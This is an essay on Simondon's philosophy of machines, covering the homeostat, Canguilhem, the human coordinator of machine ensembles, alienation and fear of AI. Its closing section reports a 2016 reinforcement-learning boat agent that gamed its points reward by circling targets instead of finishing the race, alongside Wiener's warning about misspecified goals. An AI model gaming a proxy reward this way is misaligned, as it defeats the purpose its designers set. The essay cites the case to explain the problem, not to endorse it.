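Simondon extends the argument to politics. He writes that a pure community would behave like an automaton, because it draws up a code of values to prevent changes in its structure and keep problems from arising. It gives each member a function and prizes emotional stability, since one person's initiative can upset everyone's relations. A society, in his sense, is a group of individuals who work on problems together and can question the group's own existence. He thinks every civilisation needs some automatism to hold together and enough invention to avoid a rigid over-adaptation, so he does not want to abolish community.

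In *Governing progress*, Bardin and Ferrari (2022) develop this into a general criticism of homeostasis as a model for government. They argue that a homeostatic system may change a great deal about itself, but only to preserve its stability, and never revises its goals. They extend the criticism to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who said that markets coordinate people's expectations through negative feedback. But buyers and sellers often change their aims, and prices then adjust to the new ones, so the criticism applies better to the rules a market presupposes, such as those of property and contract.

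The criticism applies more to the concept of homeostasis than to Wiener's politics. Simondon credits Wiener with analysing how rigidity keeps a community in balance. In *Cybernetics*, Wiener found strong homeostasis in small, closely knit communities and remarked that large societies have little of it.

### Ashby's homeostat

The homeostat, which the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built in the 1940s, is a hard case for Simondon. It had four units, each with a pivoting magnet whose position controlled the currents that moved the other magnets. Depending on the settings, the magnets settled near the centre or swung to the ends of their range. Whenever a magnet went beyond set limits, a relay moved a 25-position switch, which changed the strength and direction of that unit's connections. The four switches allowed 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. If Ashby reversed a connection, so that a correction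 pushed a magnet further from the centre, the switches stepped through combinations until they reached one that worked. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Homeostat* explains that the machine came to rest only when its critical variable stayed within the desired limits.

Simondon says in a note that an automaton does not change its structure and has no thresholds or sudden jumps. As a claim about all automata, this was already false when he defended his theses. Ashby had the homeostat working about ten years earlier, and it changed its own wiring in jumps whenever a magnet crossed a threshold.

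The homeostat also does not fit Simondon's contrast between training and learning. Its behaviour does not become steadily more stereotyped, because all 390,625 combinations remain available after every search. But it does not learn either, because it keeps no record of the combinations that failed and may have to search again if an earlier environment returns. Simondon therefore leaves out at least one kind of adaptation.

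Simondon's argument about ends holds for the homeostat. The machine has a fast loop, in which the magnets correct one another's positions, and a slow loop, in which a unit's wiring changes if its magnet moves further than a limit *L* from the centre. Neither loop changes *L*, which Ashby chose, so the machine can find new ways to stay within its limits but cannot change them.

In *On the Mode of Existence of Technical Objects*, Simondon denies that the homeostat solves problems, because its units only act on one another in the present. To solve a problem, he says, is to step over it by recasting its terms, which requires a future possibility to affect what happens now. His description fits the homeostat, which tries each combination without estimating the result, but it does not fit every machine, even of the 1940s. Wiener and Bigelow's predictor was meant to aim a gun at a place the aircraft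 had not yet reached. Simondon could reply that a predictor still accepts the task as its builders defined it, but his objection would then be about ends again rather than time.

Ashby saw the homeostat as an instance of a very general rule. *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* quotes his summary that every isolated system whose present state determines its next state moves towards an equilibrium and is in that sense selective. It also notes that some chaotic systems never settle. But even if Ashby was right about most systems, a marble that comes to rest at the bottom of a bowl would be selective too, so a tendency to reach equilibrium could hardly be what makes something an individual.

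### Whether changing one's ends is a mechanism

Functionalists hold that a mental capacity depends on what a process does, not on what it is made of. They can reply to Simondon that when people change their ends, something in them causes the change, and an engineer could in principle build a mechanism that does the same. For example, a third loop in the homeostat could widen *L* whenever the search lasts too long.

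The note already contains an answer to this example. The third loop is one goal-directed mechanism acting on another, and it has its own fixed standard for how long is too long. A fourth loop could change that standard, but only by applying another standard. However many loops the engineer adds, the last follows a rule that the machine did not choose.

Perhaps people are no different from automata. Di Paolo (2006) defines adaptive behaviour as behaviour that helps keep an organism's essential variables, such as its temperature, within the limits it can survive. A functionalist might say that every conversion serves some fixed standard of this kind. Hunger strikers are an obvious counterexample, since they let their bodies approach death for a cause. The functionalist could answer that they are protecting another variable, such as self-respect. But if the functionalist may add a new variable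 for every apparent change of ends, no behaviour could count against the theory.

A better functionalist reply is that there need not be a highest standard. Legislators can sometimes use a constitution's amendment procedure to change that procedure itself. Similarly, a program can store its standards, including its rule for making revisions, as data and revise each in light of the others. The processor's basic instructions stay the same, but so do the physical laws that govern a person's nerve cells during a conversion. When Simondon contrasts a machine's fixed rules with a person's changing ones, he compares the lowest level of the machine with a high level of the person.

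Simondon could say that not every change of goal is a conversion. If a fault alters *g* at random, or a programmer types in a new value, the machine has a different goal but has not resolved any conflict between its structure and what it has learned. This restriction is reasonable, but a functionalist can accept it because it only specifies what the engineer's mechanism would have to do.

Simondon's stronger answer would be that the living individual is one of the terms of its own problem. An organism dies if its temperature goes too far beyond its limits, whereas when one of the homeostat's magnets passes its limit, a switch moves and the machine is undamaged. The homeostat's limits matter only because Ashby wanted the magnets to stay within them. Adding more loops would not change that, so this answer does not depend on how complicated the machine is. But Simondon hardly develops it in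 the note, and Canguilhem's essay offers more support for it.

### Canguilhem on machines and organisms

Georges Canguilhem, who directed Simondon's thesis on machines, published "Machine and Organism" in French in 1952. Wolfe counts both men, along with Raymond Ruyer, among the main figures of French biophilosophy in the 1950s and 1960s. Canguilhem starts from the fact that organisms build, maintain, regulate and repair themselves, while a machine depends on people for its construction and upkeep. In Canguilhem's view, self-regulating machines also depend on people, because people have only grafted one machine onto another, which moves the question of how machines depend on people without changing it.

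Canguilhem also argues that machines are more purposive than organisms, because each part of a machine has a narrow task, whereas one organ can often do the work of another. When one side of a young child's brain is damaged, other areas usually keep speech intact. The biologist Robert Courrier moved a placenta from a pregnant rabbit's uterus into the abdominal cavity and removed the ovaries. The placentas left in the uterus aborted, but the transplanted one attached itself to the intestine and came to term. Hans Driesch separated the first two cells of a sea urchin's egg, and each grew into a complete larva, whereas cutting a watch in half does not produce two working watches.

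Rosenblueth and his co-authors singled out purposeful behaviour, but if Canguilhem is right, machines show it more strictly than organisms do, so it is not a sign of close kinship with life. Simondon similarly holds that the individual is more than a goal-directed mechanism. Both philosophers think a living being has a freedom with regard to ends that a machine lacks.

Canguilhem finds this freedom in far more living things than Simondon's examples cover. Revolt and conversion may distinguish people from machines, but they don't distinguish living things in general, although Simondon writes as if they did. A sea urchin does neither, yet it meets Canguilhem's criterion because its egg can reach the normal form by an abnormal route.

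Canguilhem adds that there are no monstrous machines. A calf born with two heads is still alive and may or may not manage to live with its abnormality, whereas a badly made watch is defective only by the standard of someone who wants to know the time. This supports Simondon's claim that a machine can malfunction but not revolt, because whether a machine is defective or malfunctioning is judged by the standard of the people who made or use it.

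The two also disagree about what machines are. Canguilhem treats tools and machines as organs of the human species. Lamy-Rested (2023) traces general organology, which treats technology as the externalising of organs, to a footnote in Canguilhem's essay. General organology depends on a distinction between the organic and the inorganic, and Lamy-Rested thinks Simondon's book on machines ends up blurring that distinction. This is plausible, since Simondon gives machines their own line of descent and thinks they come closer to the coherence of natural things as they become more concrete. The sharp contrast between automaton and individual therefore fits the note better than the book.

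### A principle or a report on the machines of 1958

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had written only that no qualitative difference had appeared so far. Canguilhem is also cautious and rests his case on organisms "as long as a machine cannot construct itself". In the note, Simondon applies his claims to all machines without such a reservation.

Several of Simondon's claims are nevertheless observations about existing machines. The homeostat disproves his claim that automata never change their structure. His claim that machines can be trained but cannot learn can also be tested. Reigeluth describes machine learning as the automation of learning itself, and whether such systems learn in Simondon's sense depends on what they can do.

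*The Secret Life of Machines* suggests reading the contrast as a definition, in which "living" means able to set and revise one's own ends and "dead" means merely carrying out ends one was given. This makes the distinction one of principle, but it no longer shows that any particular machine is dead. A machine that revised its own ends would count as living, and *The Secret Life of Machines* accepts that life in this sense need not be limited to biological organisms.

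Modern biology also casts doubt on the claim that a machine's ends always belong to its maker, though this claim looks more secure. Vaccari argues that Simondon's approach cannot deal properly with biotechnics, the technical use of living things. One example is bacteria modified to make human insulin. Engineers chose their function and supplied the gene for it, yet the bacteria feed, repair themselves and divide. Making insulin takes energy, so descendants that lose the gene can outgrow the rest. These descendants have not revolted or undergone a conversion, but they are not just malfunctioning either, since they are doing well by the standard of their own survival. Something that people design for a purpose can therefore have a good of its own.

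Simondon's distinction is sound in principle, because a being that can question its ends differs in kind from one that can only pursue them. But he generalised from the machines he knew when he claimed that every machine can only pursue its ends. Applying his claim to a later machine requires finding out whether what the machine learns can change what counts as success for it, and whether failure harms the machine itself or only its users.

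## The human being as coordinator of machines

Simondon thinks that machines answer questions in fixed terms and that only living individuals face problems, so he assigns the problems that arise between machines to people. In the introduction to *On the Mode of Existence of Technical Objects*, he describes the human being as the permanent organiser of a set of open machines, the living interpreter of each machine to the others, and their inventor. Near the end of the book, in a passage that Crevoisier and Widmaier include, he adds that this person's role is more to make machines compatible than to govern them.

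A coordinator, in this sense, works among machines and determines how they can act on one another. The coordinator organises them by deciding which to connect, and interprets between them by deciding what a signal from one should do in another. If no existing connection works, the coordinator has to invent one.

### Overseer, worker and user

In the earlier example, a cutting machine feeds a press and slows down as its blade wears. An overseer sees that the cutter has fallen behind and speeds it up. A worker fills the gaps by feeding the press by hand. A user pushes the start button and collects whatever comes out. Only a coordinator changes how the two machines affect each other. Noticing that the press runs at its own fixed rate, the coordinator fits a switch that each part closes as it slides into place, so that the press comes down only when a part is there.

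Simondon rejects the picture of a person overseeing machines like a troop of slaves. An overseer deals with each slave separately and needs to know only whether the slave obeys. Lamarre (2012) points out in *Humans and Machines* that people tend to work over machines or under them, so the picture has some basis in fact. But he thinks that describing the relation as slavery or freedom only repeats this arrangement, because people then try either to escape from machines or to subdue them for good.

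Simondon holds that people work, in the strict sense, when they cannot entrust a task to a technical object and have to use their own body and attention. Machines now hold and move the tools that workers once carried, so anyone who thinks that carrying tools is the purpose of human beings will see the machine as a competitor. Simondon replies that carrying tools was never our true nature.

A user who only sets off a prearranged process learns nothing from the machine. Simondon compares a machine that people merely use to a book propped under a table leg, which contains as much as ever but which nobody is reading.

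These are roles rather than classes of people, and the owner of a small workshop may play all of them in one morning.

### The conductor and the orchestra

Simondon compares the human coordinator of machines to a conductor, who can direct the players, he writes, because he interprets the same piece as they do and with the same intensity. The conductor sets the tempo but adjusts it in response to what he hears from the players. They also influence one another through him. If the oboist lingers over a phrase, the conductor can hold back the strings, even though the violinists in the last row may hardly have heard the oboe.

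The comparison with a conductor explains how a person can direct an ensemble without dictating to it, and why direct contact between the members is sometimes not enough. Sound takes about 0.06 seconds to travel twenty metres, half the length of a semiquaver at 120 beats a minute. Players on opposite sides of a large stage would have trouble staying together if they followed each other only by ear, but they all see the conductor's beat at practically the same moment. The members of a string quartet sit close enough to manage without a conductor.

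Simondon compares the human being to a conductor, who stands in front of the orchestra, usually on a platform and with authority over the players. Yet he also says that the human being is "among the machines that work with him". The platform probably doesn't matter, since Simondon admires airport control towers and railway control centres as key points of a network, and a controller in a tower looks down on the runway but depends on the pilots' reports. "Among" must mean that the coordinator receives information from the machines and sends information to them.

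Orchestras without conductors are a more serious difficulty. Persimfans, founded in Moscow in 1922, seated its players in a circle so that they could see one another. In the Orpheus Chamber Orchestra, which has played in New York since 1972, a small group of players, different for each piece, works out the interpretation before the full orchestra rehearses. Both orchestras needed coordination, but the players shared the job and did much of it before the concert.

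They could do so because every player understands music. Simondon does not think machines understand anything, so if they need a coordinator, it is for a reason that does not apply to musicians. The comparison therefore illustrates what a coordinator does without showing that machines need one. It also leaves out invention, because a conductor performs a score somebody else has written. Simondon's coordinator is closer to an arranger, who rewrites a piece for whatever instruments are available.

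### Why open machines would need a person

The argument has to be assembled from several of Simondon's texts. It starts from his view that a machine's structure fixes in advance what information it can take in. Machines not built for each other therefore usually cannot use each other's signals, so something has to translate between them. Finding the translation is a problem rather than a question, because neither machine's terms include the other's.

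Solving such a problem takes anticipation. In the 1958 book, Simondon compares certain inventions to an arch, which is stable only once it is complete. The builder has to hold up the stones on a frame and know in advance that they will support one another. Guimbal's turbine is similar, since nobody could have built its generator first and found a place for it later. Simondon is writing about single machines, but an ensemble can have the same character if none of its machines works properly until all of them are connected. He concludes that inventive anticipation is the work of a living being, and that neither nature nor existing technical objects can supply it.

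If each step of the argument holds, an ensemble of open machines permanently needs a person. But several very large ensembles run from minute to minute with little human help.

### Electricity grids and the need for an interpreter

The large generators in an alternating-current grid turn in step, at a speed that corresponds to 50 hertz in Europe. When people switch on more appliances, the generators slow down very slightly and the frequency falls across the whole grid. A governor on each participating generator responds by admitting more steam or water. The increase in power is

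Δ*P* = −(*P*ₘ / *R*) × (Δ*f* / *f*₀),

where *P*ₘ is the generator's maximum power, *f*₀ the normal frequency, Δ*f* the deviation from it, and *R* a setting called the droop. With a droop of 5%, a 500-megawatt generator adds 20 megawatts when the frequency falls by 0.1 hertz. A slower automatic control then brings the frequency back to 50 hertz over the next few minutes.

No one translates between the generators while this happens. They do not exchange messages either, because the frequency each one measures already reflects what all the others are doing. So when machines respond to the same quantity, the fact that each takes in only its own kind of information does not mean that someone has to interpret between them.

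Simondon anticipated this objection in part. He grants that one oscillator can synchronise another directly, but says that a person still adjusts the margin of indeterminacy so that the two can exchange as much information as possible. The droop, a small permitted deviation in frequency that engineers build into each governor, is an adjustment of this kind. Without it, two governors would each keep correcting until their own meters read exactly 50 hertz. If the readings differed even slightly, one governor would keep opening its valve while the other kept closing its own, until one generator carried as much of the load as it could and the other carried none.

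This reply shows that ensembles need a coordinator at the start, not that they need one all the time. Droop is a good example of a margin that lets machines work together, but an engineer can choose the droop setting before the generator joins the grid.

### Internet routing and the difference between problems and questions

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks. Routers at their borders use a common set of rules, the Border Gateway Protocol, to announce to neighbouring routers which blocks of addresses they can reach. If someone cuts a cable, the routers on either side withdraw the routes that used it, their neighbours pass on the withdrawal, and traffic soon takes another path. In Simondon's terms, finding that path is only a question, because every possible answer is a kind of route that the protocol already describes.

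In February 2008 the Pakistani government ordered the country's networks to block YouTube. Pakistan Telecom did so by announcing a route that led nowhere for 256 of YouTube's addresses. The announcement was meant for use inside Pakistan, but it reached the company's international provider, which passed it on to the rest of the world. YouTube was announcing the same addresses as part of a block of 1,024, and when two blocks overlap, routers use the route for the smaller one. For about two hours, much of the world's traffic for YouTube went towards Pakistan and was lost.

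The routers had all followed their rules, but the rules had no term for whether a network was entitled to announce an address, so no router could detect the problem. Engineers ended the disruption by announcing equally small and even smaller address blocks for YouTube, and by getting the provider to withdraw the false route. This supports Simondon's claim that a machine cannot deal with a difficulty that its terms leave out.

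But engineers have since created signed records of which network may announce which addresses, and many routers now check announcements against them. For those routers, what was a problem in 2008 is now a question. Successful coordinators often turn problems into questions, so the boundary between the two moves over time, though Simondon can still say that someone had to move it.

### Schedulers and anticipation

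In a large data centre, software assigns programs to computers. A scheduler such as Kubernetes, which Google released in 2014, places each program on a computer with enough free memory and processing power to meet the program's stated needs. If that computer fails, the scheduler starts the program on another. It can also change the number of copies of a program. The new number is *n* × *m* / *m*\*, rounded up, where *n* is the current number of copies, *m* is the average number of requests waiting at each, and *m*\* is the average that the engineers consider acceptable. For example, if four copies have an average of 90 requests waiting and the target is 60, the scheduler increases the number of copies to six.

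The rule works well when the copies are the bottleneck. If they are all waiting for one overloaded database, two more copies will send it more queries and lengthen the delay, and the scheduler, following the rule, will then add still more copies. An engineer who looks at how the programs depend on one another might put a cache of recent answers between them and the database. The scheduler cannot do this, because it can only add, remove or move copies.

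So far the case favours Simondon, because this scheduler cannot anticipate a new arrangement, but another machine might. Ashby's homeostat found workable arrangements by trial, without foresight. Trial is a poor method for a live ensemble, since five machines with ten settings each allow 100,000 combinations and a single bad one might black out a city. But a program can try the combinations in a simulation, where failures do little harm, and that is a form of anticipation. Programs can also write the code that connects other programs, so they are no longer confined to a list of settings.

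Simondon says that inventive anticipation is absent from technical objects "already constituted", which leaves open the possibility that later machines could have it. His description was nearly right about the machines of 1958. But to conclude from it that ensembles will always need a human being, he would have to show that anticipation requires life, which he assumes in this passage without argument.

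### Running, repairing and redesigning

Whether an ensemble still needs a coordinator depends on the task. It can often keep running without one, as the grid and the routers do. This is possible when engineers have given its machines a common signal and foreseen the kinds of disturbance that occur.

Some repairs need a human coordinator, and others don't. Software can replace a failed copy of a program, and routers can send traffic around a broken cable. Mending the cable usually takes a crew, but a technician who splices glass fibres is carrying tools, in Simondon's sense, rather than coordinating machines. Repair needs a coordinator when every machine works and the fault lies in how they are connected.

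The European blackout of 4 November 2006 began when the German grid company E.ON Netz switched off a power line across the river Ems so that a cruise ship could pass beneath it. The power moved to other lines, including one that E.ON Netz shared with a neighbouring company, RWE. The protective relays at the two ends of this line had different limits, and the staff at E.ON Netz did not take into account the lower one at RWE's end. Hoping to reduce the current, they reconnected part of a substation without first calculating the effect. The current rose instead, the line disconnected, and within seconds the European grid had split into three parts. Some 15 million households lost power.

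People and automatic devices both contributed to the accident and to the recovery. In the western part, where the frequency fell to about 49 hertz, relays cut off enough customers to save the rest, faster than any operator could have. Operators then reconnected the three parts in less than an hour. The accident shows that nobody was responsible for the relation between two relays, although each company understood its own. It does not show that people coordinate well.

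Simondon's case is strongest when it comes to redesign. German rules once required solar installations to disconnect as soon as the grid frequency reached 50.2 hertz. This was a sensible precaution when there were few panels on the grid. By about 2010 there were so many that several gigawatts could have switched off at once, while Europe's fast reserves could cover a sudden loss of only three gigawatts. Starting in 2012, Germany had about 300,000 installations adjusted so that they would no longer all disconnect together. None of them had been faulty, and the problem came from a relation among them that did not exist when engineers wrote the rule.

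"Permanent organiser" is therefore defensible if it means that the work of coordination never ends, because new machines keep joining the ensemble and changing what the old ones do, but not if it means that someone must always be present, as a conductor is throughout a concert. The defensible reading gives up part of the original picture, in which the coordinator lives among the machines. An engineer who changes a setting every few years is a coordinator by definition but hardly lives among them.

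### What the coordinator has to know

The coordinator needs to know how machines relate to one another, which is different from knowing how to use them. Simondon (2017) compares this with understanding foreigners. Someone who knows people only as foreign to himself tends to dislike them all or admire them all, however many he meets. He begins to understand them when he sees how two people who are foreign to each other get on. Simondon says that knowing one machine, or even several, is likewise not enough, and that a person has to observe how machines relate to each other when he is not part of the relation. The staff at E.ON Netz could have known every detail of their own relays without learning what they needed to know about RWE's.

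Simondon doubts that the people closest to machines have this knowledge. Workers who repeat the same movements every day stop noticing how the machine is built. Owners and managers see it in terms of costs and results, and scientists see it as the application of a law. He thinks the best candidate is an "organization engineer", a kind of sociologist or psychologist of machines who lives among them as their responsible conscience.

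Simondon's account of the coordinator looks like a description of a technical elite. If ordinary workers are too close to machines to understand them and owners are too far away, authority over technical ensembles seems to pass to a small group of experts. Their decisions are not purely technical. For example, before relays can disconnect customers in an emergency, someone has to decide which districts will lose power first, and the phrase "making machines compatible" understates that decision.

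In the same introduction, Simondon condemns the technocrat's desire for unconditional power and proposes that everyone should learn the basic principles of technology. According to Alioui, this shared knowledge is meant to make society less likely to divide into those who act and those who are acted upon. Simondon also hoped for an economic arrangement in which people would own, choose and maintain the machines they use.

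The reply answers the charge about his intentions and part of the charge about results. General literacy lets people read a contract and object to it without being lawyers, and wider technical knowledge could likewise let them understand and object to a plan to cut off power. Ownership helps less, since a farmer can maintain his own tractor but no household can maintain a continental grid. Large ensembles require specialists, and Alioui himself thinks Simondon's 1958 position is hard to reconcile with the apparent practical need for a division of labour.

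Knowing how a technical system works also does not give people power over it. People who understand how a grid sheds load still cannot influence the order of disconnection unless the company publishes it and a public body can change it. Simondon describes good government as a circular relation in which those in authority receive information from the people and machines they govern. But he expects a reformed culture to restore this relation, and he does not say which institutions would let the governed overrule a coordinator.

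## Fear and worship of machines as forms of alienation

Simondon expects so much from a reformed culture because he thinks the existing one misrepresents machines. He opens the introduction to his 1958 book, published in Spanish as *El modo de existencia de los objetos técnicos* (Simondon, 2018), by describing culture as a system of defence against technics, his word for technical activity and what it produces. The defenders believe they are protecting humanity because they assume that technical objects contain nothing human. Simondon answers that a machine consists of human gestures fixed in a working structure. For example, a pump's valve closes at the right moment because someone worked out when it should close.

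Simondon compares hostility to machines with xenophobia, because a person who hates machines overlooks the human thought in them, much as a person who hates foreigners fails to recognise them as human. He gives philosophers a duty here like the one they had in the abolition of slavery. He wants people to recognise the humanity of the inventors and builders. He does not mean that machines have rights, since he denies that they have an inner life.

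Simondon calls this failure of recognition alienation, meaning estrangement from something that is partly one's own. He finds "the most powerful cause of alienation in the contemporary world" in the misunderstanding of machines (translation quoted in Benabdallah and Peek, 2024). He attributes this alienation to people's ignorance of how machines work and to a culture that does not count machines among the things it considers meaningful, rather than to the machines themselves.

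### Fear, worship and the wish for magic

According to Simondon, educated people hold two contradictory views of machines. They treat a machine as an assembly of matter that has a use but no meaning, which they would never say of a painting. Yet they also speak of machines that threaten humanity, as if machines had intentions, though they would think it absurd to credit a painted figure with a good or bad will. They try to combine the two views by insisting that machines must serve humanity, because they assume that enslaving machines is a sure way to prevent them from rebelling.

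Simondon traces the worship of machines to the same culture. People who know machines well see that machines have a meaning and want others to respect them. But the culture honours only works of art and sacred things, and does not count machines as art, so their admirers make them sacred. These admirers then rank machines by how automatic they are, a standard Simondon rejects because making a machine automatic means giving up possible uses. Frightened people and worshippers therefore both imagine a machine that acts entirely by itself, whether to attack people or to do everything for them.

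This explanation fits engineers better than ordinary buyers, whom Simondon discusses in his lecture course of 1960–61. In a passage on the washing machine that Reigeluth quotes, Simondon recalls old fairy tales in which gnomes finish an exhausted housewife's work while she sleeps. He says that a modern washing machine is magical because it is automatic, not because it is a machine, and that "modern" means "magical" to its user. Reigeluth adds that a breakdown is dramatic because it exposes how little the owner knows, and the owner then needs a specialist to restore the magic.

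The passage describes advertising well but is unfair to the housewife. Washing a family's clothes by hand could take a whole day, so she had a good reason to want a machine that ran unattended, whether or not she understood it. Wanting automatism is a mistake only when someone takes automatism as proof of quality, as Simondon's car buyers did.

Simondon also links attitudes toward technology to the level at which it was changing. In the eighteenth century, inventors mostly improved tools and components, which did not disturb people's habits, and educated people expected steady progress. In the nineteenth century, complete machines took over the handling of tools from workers, who saw them as rivals, and people began to describe progress as conquest or catastrophe. Simondon hoped that the large ensembles of the twentieth century would calm these passions, because information and regulation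 produce stability. This was optimistic even in 1958, when the newest ensembles included networks of radars and computers meant to warn of nuclear attack.

### The robot and the automaton

In Simondon's account, the fear of hostile machines begins with a wish for power. Someone who wants to dominate other people imagines an android, a machine in human form. They dream of a machine that can think, and then of machines that can will and live, so that they can stay behind them and triumph without danger or any feeling of weakness. A ruler, for example, might want soldiers who never refuse an order. Simondon says that such a person abdicates before the machine and hands over their own humanity, because they wanted it to think and will for them.

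The word "robot" has a similar history. It comes from Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, in which a company sells artificial workers who eventually rebel and kill almost everyone. Simondon insists that the robot does not exist and is no more a machine than a statue is a living being. He uses the word more narrowly than engineers do, as he had explained in a 1953 text that Alombert includes.

In the 1953 text, a robot imitates a human being for a spectator. Simondon begins the robot's history with the Greek statue. Legend credited Daedalus with separating the statue's legs so that it seemed about to run away, and later sculptors hollowed out the pupils to give depth to the gaze. He also includes the statue of Memnon in Egypt, which made a sound when the rising sun struck it. These illusions all need a spectator, but an automaton such as the binary calculating machine does not, because its purpose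 is to do a task by its own methods.

By this definition, a mannequin that waves from a shop window is a robot, because its waving has no point without people to see it. A welding arm in a car factory is an automaton, even if its manufacturer calls it a robot, because it would go on joining metal if everyone left.

The distinction works less well when a machine does its task by imitating people. Engineers train language models largely by having them predict text people have written. A model can then translate a letter or correct a program, which are an automaton's tasks, by producing what a person might have written. It may also say "I" and express sympathy, which can give a user the illusion of company. Simondon assumed that a machine would do a human task in its own way and that imitation was for show. With a language model, one has to ask which features help with the task and which only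 make the model seem human.

### Simondon's alienation and Marx's

Karl Marx used "alienation" for the condition of workers who sell their labour and have no control over what they make or how. Simondon takes Marx's theory to be mainly about property. Eighteenth-century artisans owned their tools, but nineteenth-century factory workers did not own the machines they used. Simondon agrees that this loss matters, but in a passage that Reigeluth quotes, he says that alienation also arises in the individual's body and mind, apart from any collective relation to the means of production.

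A worker who feeds a planing machine puts in rough timber and takes out smooth boards. In an extract that Crevoisier and Widmaier reproduce, Simondon says that such workers know what enters the machine and what leaves it but not what happens inside. The owner doesn't know either. Both are alienated, in Simondon's sense, because they use the machine without technical knowledge. Reigeluth explains that, for Simondon, workers understand components and owners understand ensembles, but neither understands the individual machine. Reconciling the two classes would therefore not give either of them that understanding.

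The point about ownership is a good one, because nationalising a factory changes neither how its machines run nor what the workers who feed them know about them. *Introduction to Simondon* notes that Simondon considered Soviet collectivism, American capitalism and the planned economies of Western Europe all mismatched with their own technology.

In *On the Mode of Existence of Technical Objects*, Simondon writes that work itself is the source of alienation and that the economic alienation Marx described may be only one form of it. Workers have to watch the material and the result they want, so they lose sight of the operation that connects the two. He thinks industrial psychologists, who tried to improve relations among staff, made the same mistake as Marxists by looking for the cause of alienation outside work.

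This claim is false of work in the ordinary sense. A mechanic who listens to an engine to find a fault is working, and is paying attention to exactly what is happening inside it. Simondon would call this technical activity rather than work, but that makes work alienating by definition. The interesting question is then how much of their paid time people can spend on technical activity.

Simondon hopes instead for a different relation between people. Combes explains in *Simondon. Individu et collectivité* that he places work in a "natural" kind of social life, in which a group responds to its conditions of life and each member has a function. He contrasts this with the transindividual, a relation that people form through their unrealised potentials and that changes them as the group takes shape. Simondon thinks a technical object can support such a relation. Someone who works out why a pump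 has a valve repeats part of the inventor's thinking, even if the inventor died a century ago.

### Machine-breakers and power

One of Reigeluth's two objections to this treatment of Marx is that Marx's theory was never only about property. The manuscripts of 1844 support this objection. In them, Marx describes workers as estranged from their product, their activity, their human nature and one another, and treats private property first as a consequence of alienated labour and only later as a cause. Marx was therefore much closer to Simondon than Simondon recognised, although Marx blamed a particular organisation of labour, not work itself.

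Reigeluth's other objection is that the workers who broke machines in the early nineteenth century did not necessarily despise or fear technology, and may have been fighting employers who had more power than they did. The history of the English Luddites strongly supports this, because they chose their targets carefully and did not act out of ignorance of the machine. The stocking frames they broke in Nottinghamshire from 1811 were of a type invented in 1589, which knitters had used for generations. The Luddites often spared the frames of employers who paid the customary rates and broke those of employers who cut wages or produced shoddy stockings.

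Reigeluth also points out that the owner's alienation is comfortable. As long as the law and the police protect their property, owners can command other people's skills without feeling their own lack of skill, while workers feel the loss every day. Calling both alienated may be correct in Simondon's sense, but it leaves out how much each suffers and what each can do about it.

Simondon took power into account. In *Culture and technics*, he observes that revolts against technology in the name of culture usually come from small groups, because more powerful groups are changing their environment. The small groups experience these changes as "consequences that are imposed without premisses". In a passage Reigeluth quotes, Simondon also wrote that machines enslave people only when the community has already enslaved the machines. He meant a community that values nothing but output.

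But Simondon then treats the conflict as one between local and planetary scales of technology, and sides with the planetary. He praises great technical acts as wagers that accept danger. His example is Gustave Eiffel, who built the two halves of the Garabit Viaduct's arch out over a gorge, held up only by cables until they met, and declared that there would be no wind. Eiffel was betting on his own bridge. But when a government floods a valley to make a reservoir, the villagers bear much of the loss from someone else's wager, so they could object to the dam even if they understood it perfectly.

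Simondon is right that workers would still not understand their machines after a transfer of ownership, but Reigeluth is also right that understanding them would not give workers power.

### A technical culture for everyone

Simondon's remedy is technical culture, a shared understanding of machines that schools would teach as widely as literature. He wants to add to the existing culture without destroying it. He argues that the existing culture contains technical ideas, but that they come from the crafts and farming of past centuries. He mentions Cincinnatus, the Roman who was ploughing when messengers came to ask him to take command. A ruler like that knew from experience the work of the people he governed. Modern leaders still use the old images without the experience, so power becomes a matter of rhetoric. For example, a minister may promise to keep a firm hand on the tiller without ever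 having steered a boat or asked how a power grid regulates itself.

This education would teach general patterns of causation and regulation, such as feedback, more than facts about particular devices. Simondon wanted a new profession to study these patterns, the technologist or "mechanologist", alongside the psychologist and the sociologist. Reigeluth, drawing on Vincent Beaubois, explains that knowing such a pattern means running it in one's own thought, and that this knowledge is intellectual, sensory and practical at once. A pupil who knows negative feedback in this way can see that a shower with a slow response alternates between scalding and freezing because the bather keeps correcting for water that left the tap several seconds earlier. A pupil could recite the definition of negative feedback and still be unable to explain this.

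Technical culture would also change what people find beautiful. Simondon's example, which Crevoisier and Widmaier include, is a radio relay on a mountain. Someone who doesn't know what it is sees a modest tower with a metal grille, while someone who does can imagine the beam passing through cloud and fog to a similar tower on the next mountain, and can admire how well the engineers chose the two summits. This admiration depends on understanding, unlike awe at a machine's mysterious powers.

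*Introduction to Simondon* objects that this programme takes the position of power for granted and relies on political institutions to be neutral. If a government or company that profits from people's dependence on machines writes the syllabus, it has little reason to explain how the machines work. A school can also teach feedback thoroughly while treating the present ownership of technology as inevitable. This is a serious gap in Simondon's plan for putting technical culture into practice, though it does not show that the knowledge would be useless to those who acquired it.

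### Whether fear of AI repeats the robot myth

Perone, in a blog post on machine learning and philosophy, applies Simondon's diagnosis to artificial intelligence. He compares people who want to slow the construction of data centres with the Luddites and attributes both movements to alienation, meaning ignorance of what machines are. But he also says that the Luddites were concerned about pay and the quality of goods, which is enough to explain what they did. People who oppose a data centre because of its noise or electricity demand do not attribute intentions to computers either, and some of them may know exactly how much power it uses.

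Simondon's diagnosis is more plausible for fears of a machine uprising. The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued that stories about AI taking over the world project the psychology of a domineering male onto intelligence. He points out that intelligence does not by itself make anything want to rule. His argument is close to Simondon's view that the hostile robot is the fantasy of someone who wants to dominate. It is a good criticism of many films, and of anyone who expects an AI system to resent its treatment just because it is intelligent.

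However, the main argument for the danger of AI does not depend on machines feeling resentment or any other emotion. Wiener stated an early version of it in *Science* in 1960. He warned that if people set a machine to work and cannot interfere with it quickly enough, they had better be sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want. He recalled Goethe's poem about a sorcerer's apprentice who enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot make it stop, so that it floods the house by doing what he told it to do.

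In 2016 researchers at OpenAI described a program they had trained to play a boat-racing game. They wanted it to win races but rewarded it for points, which the game gave for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but it scored on average about 20% higher than human players.

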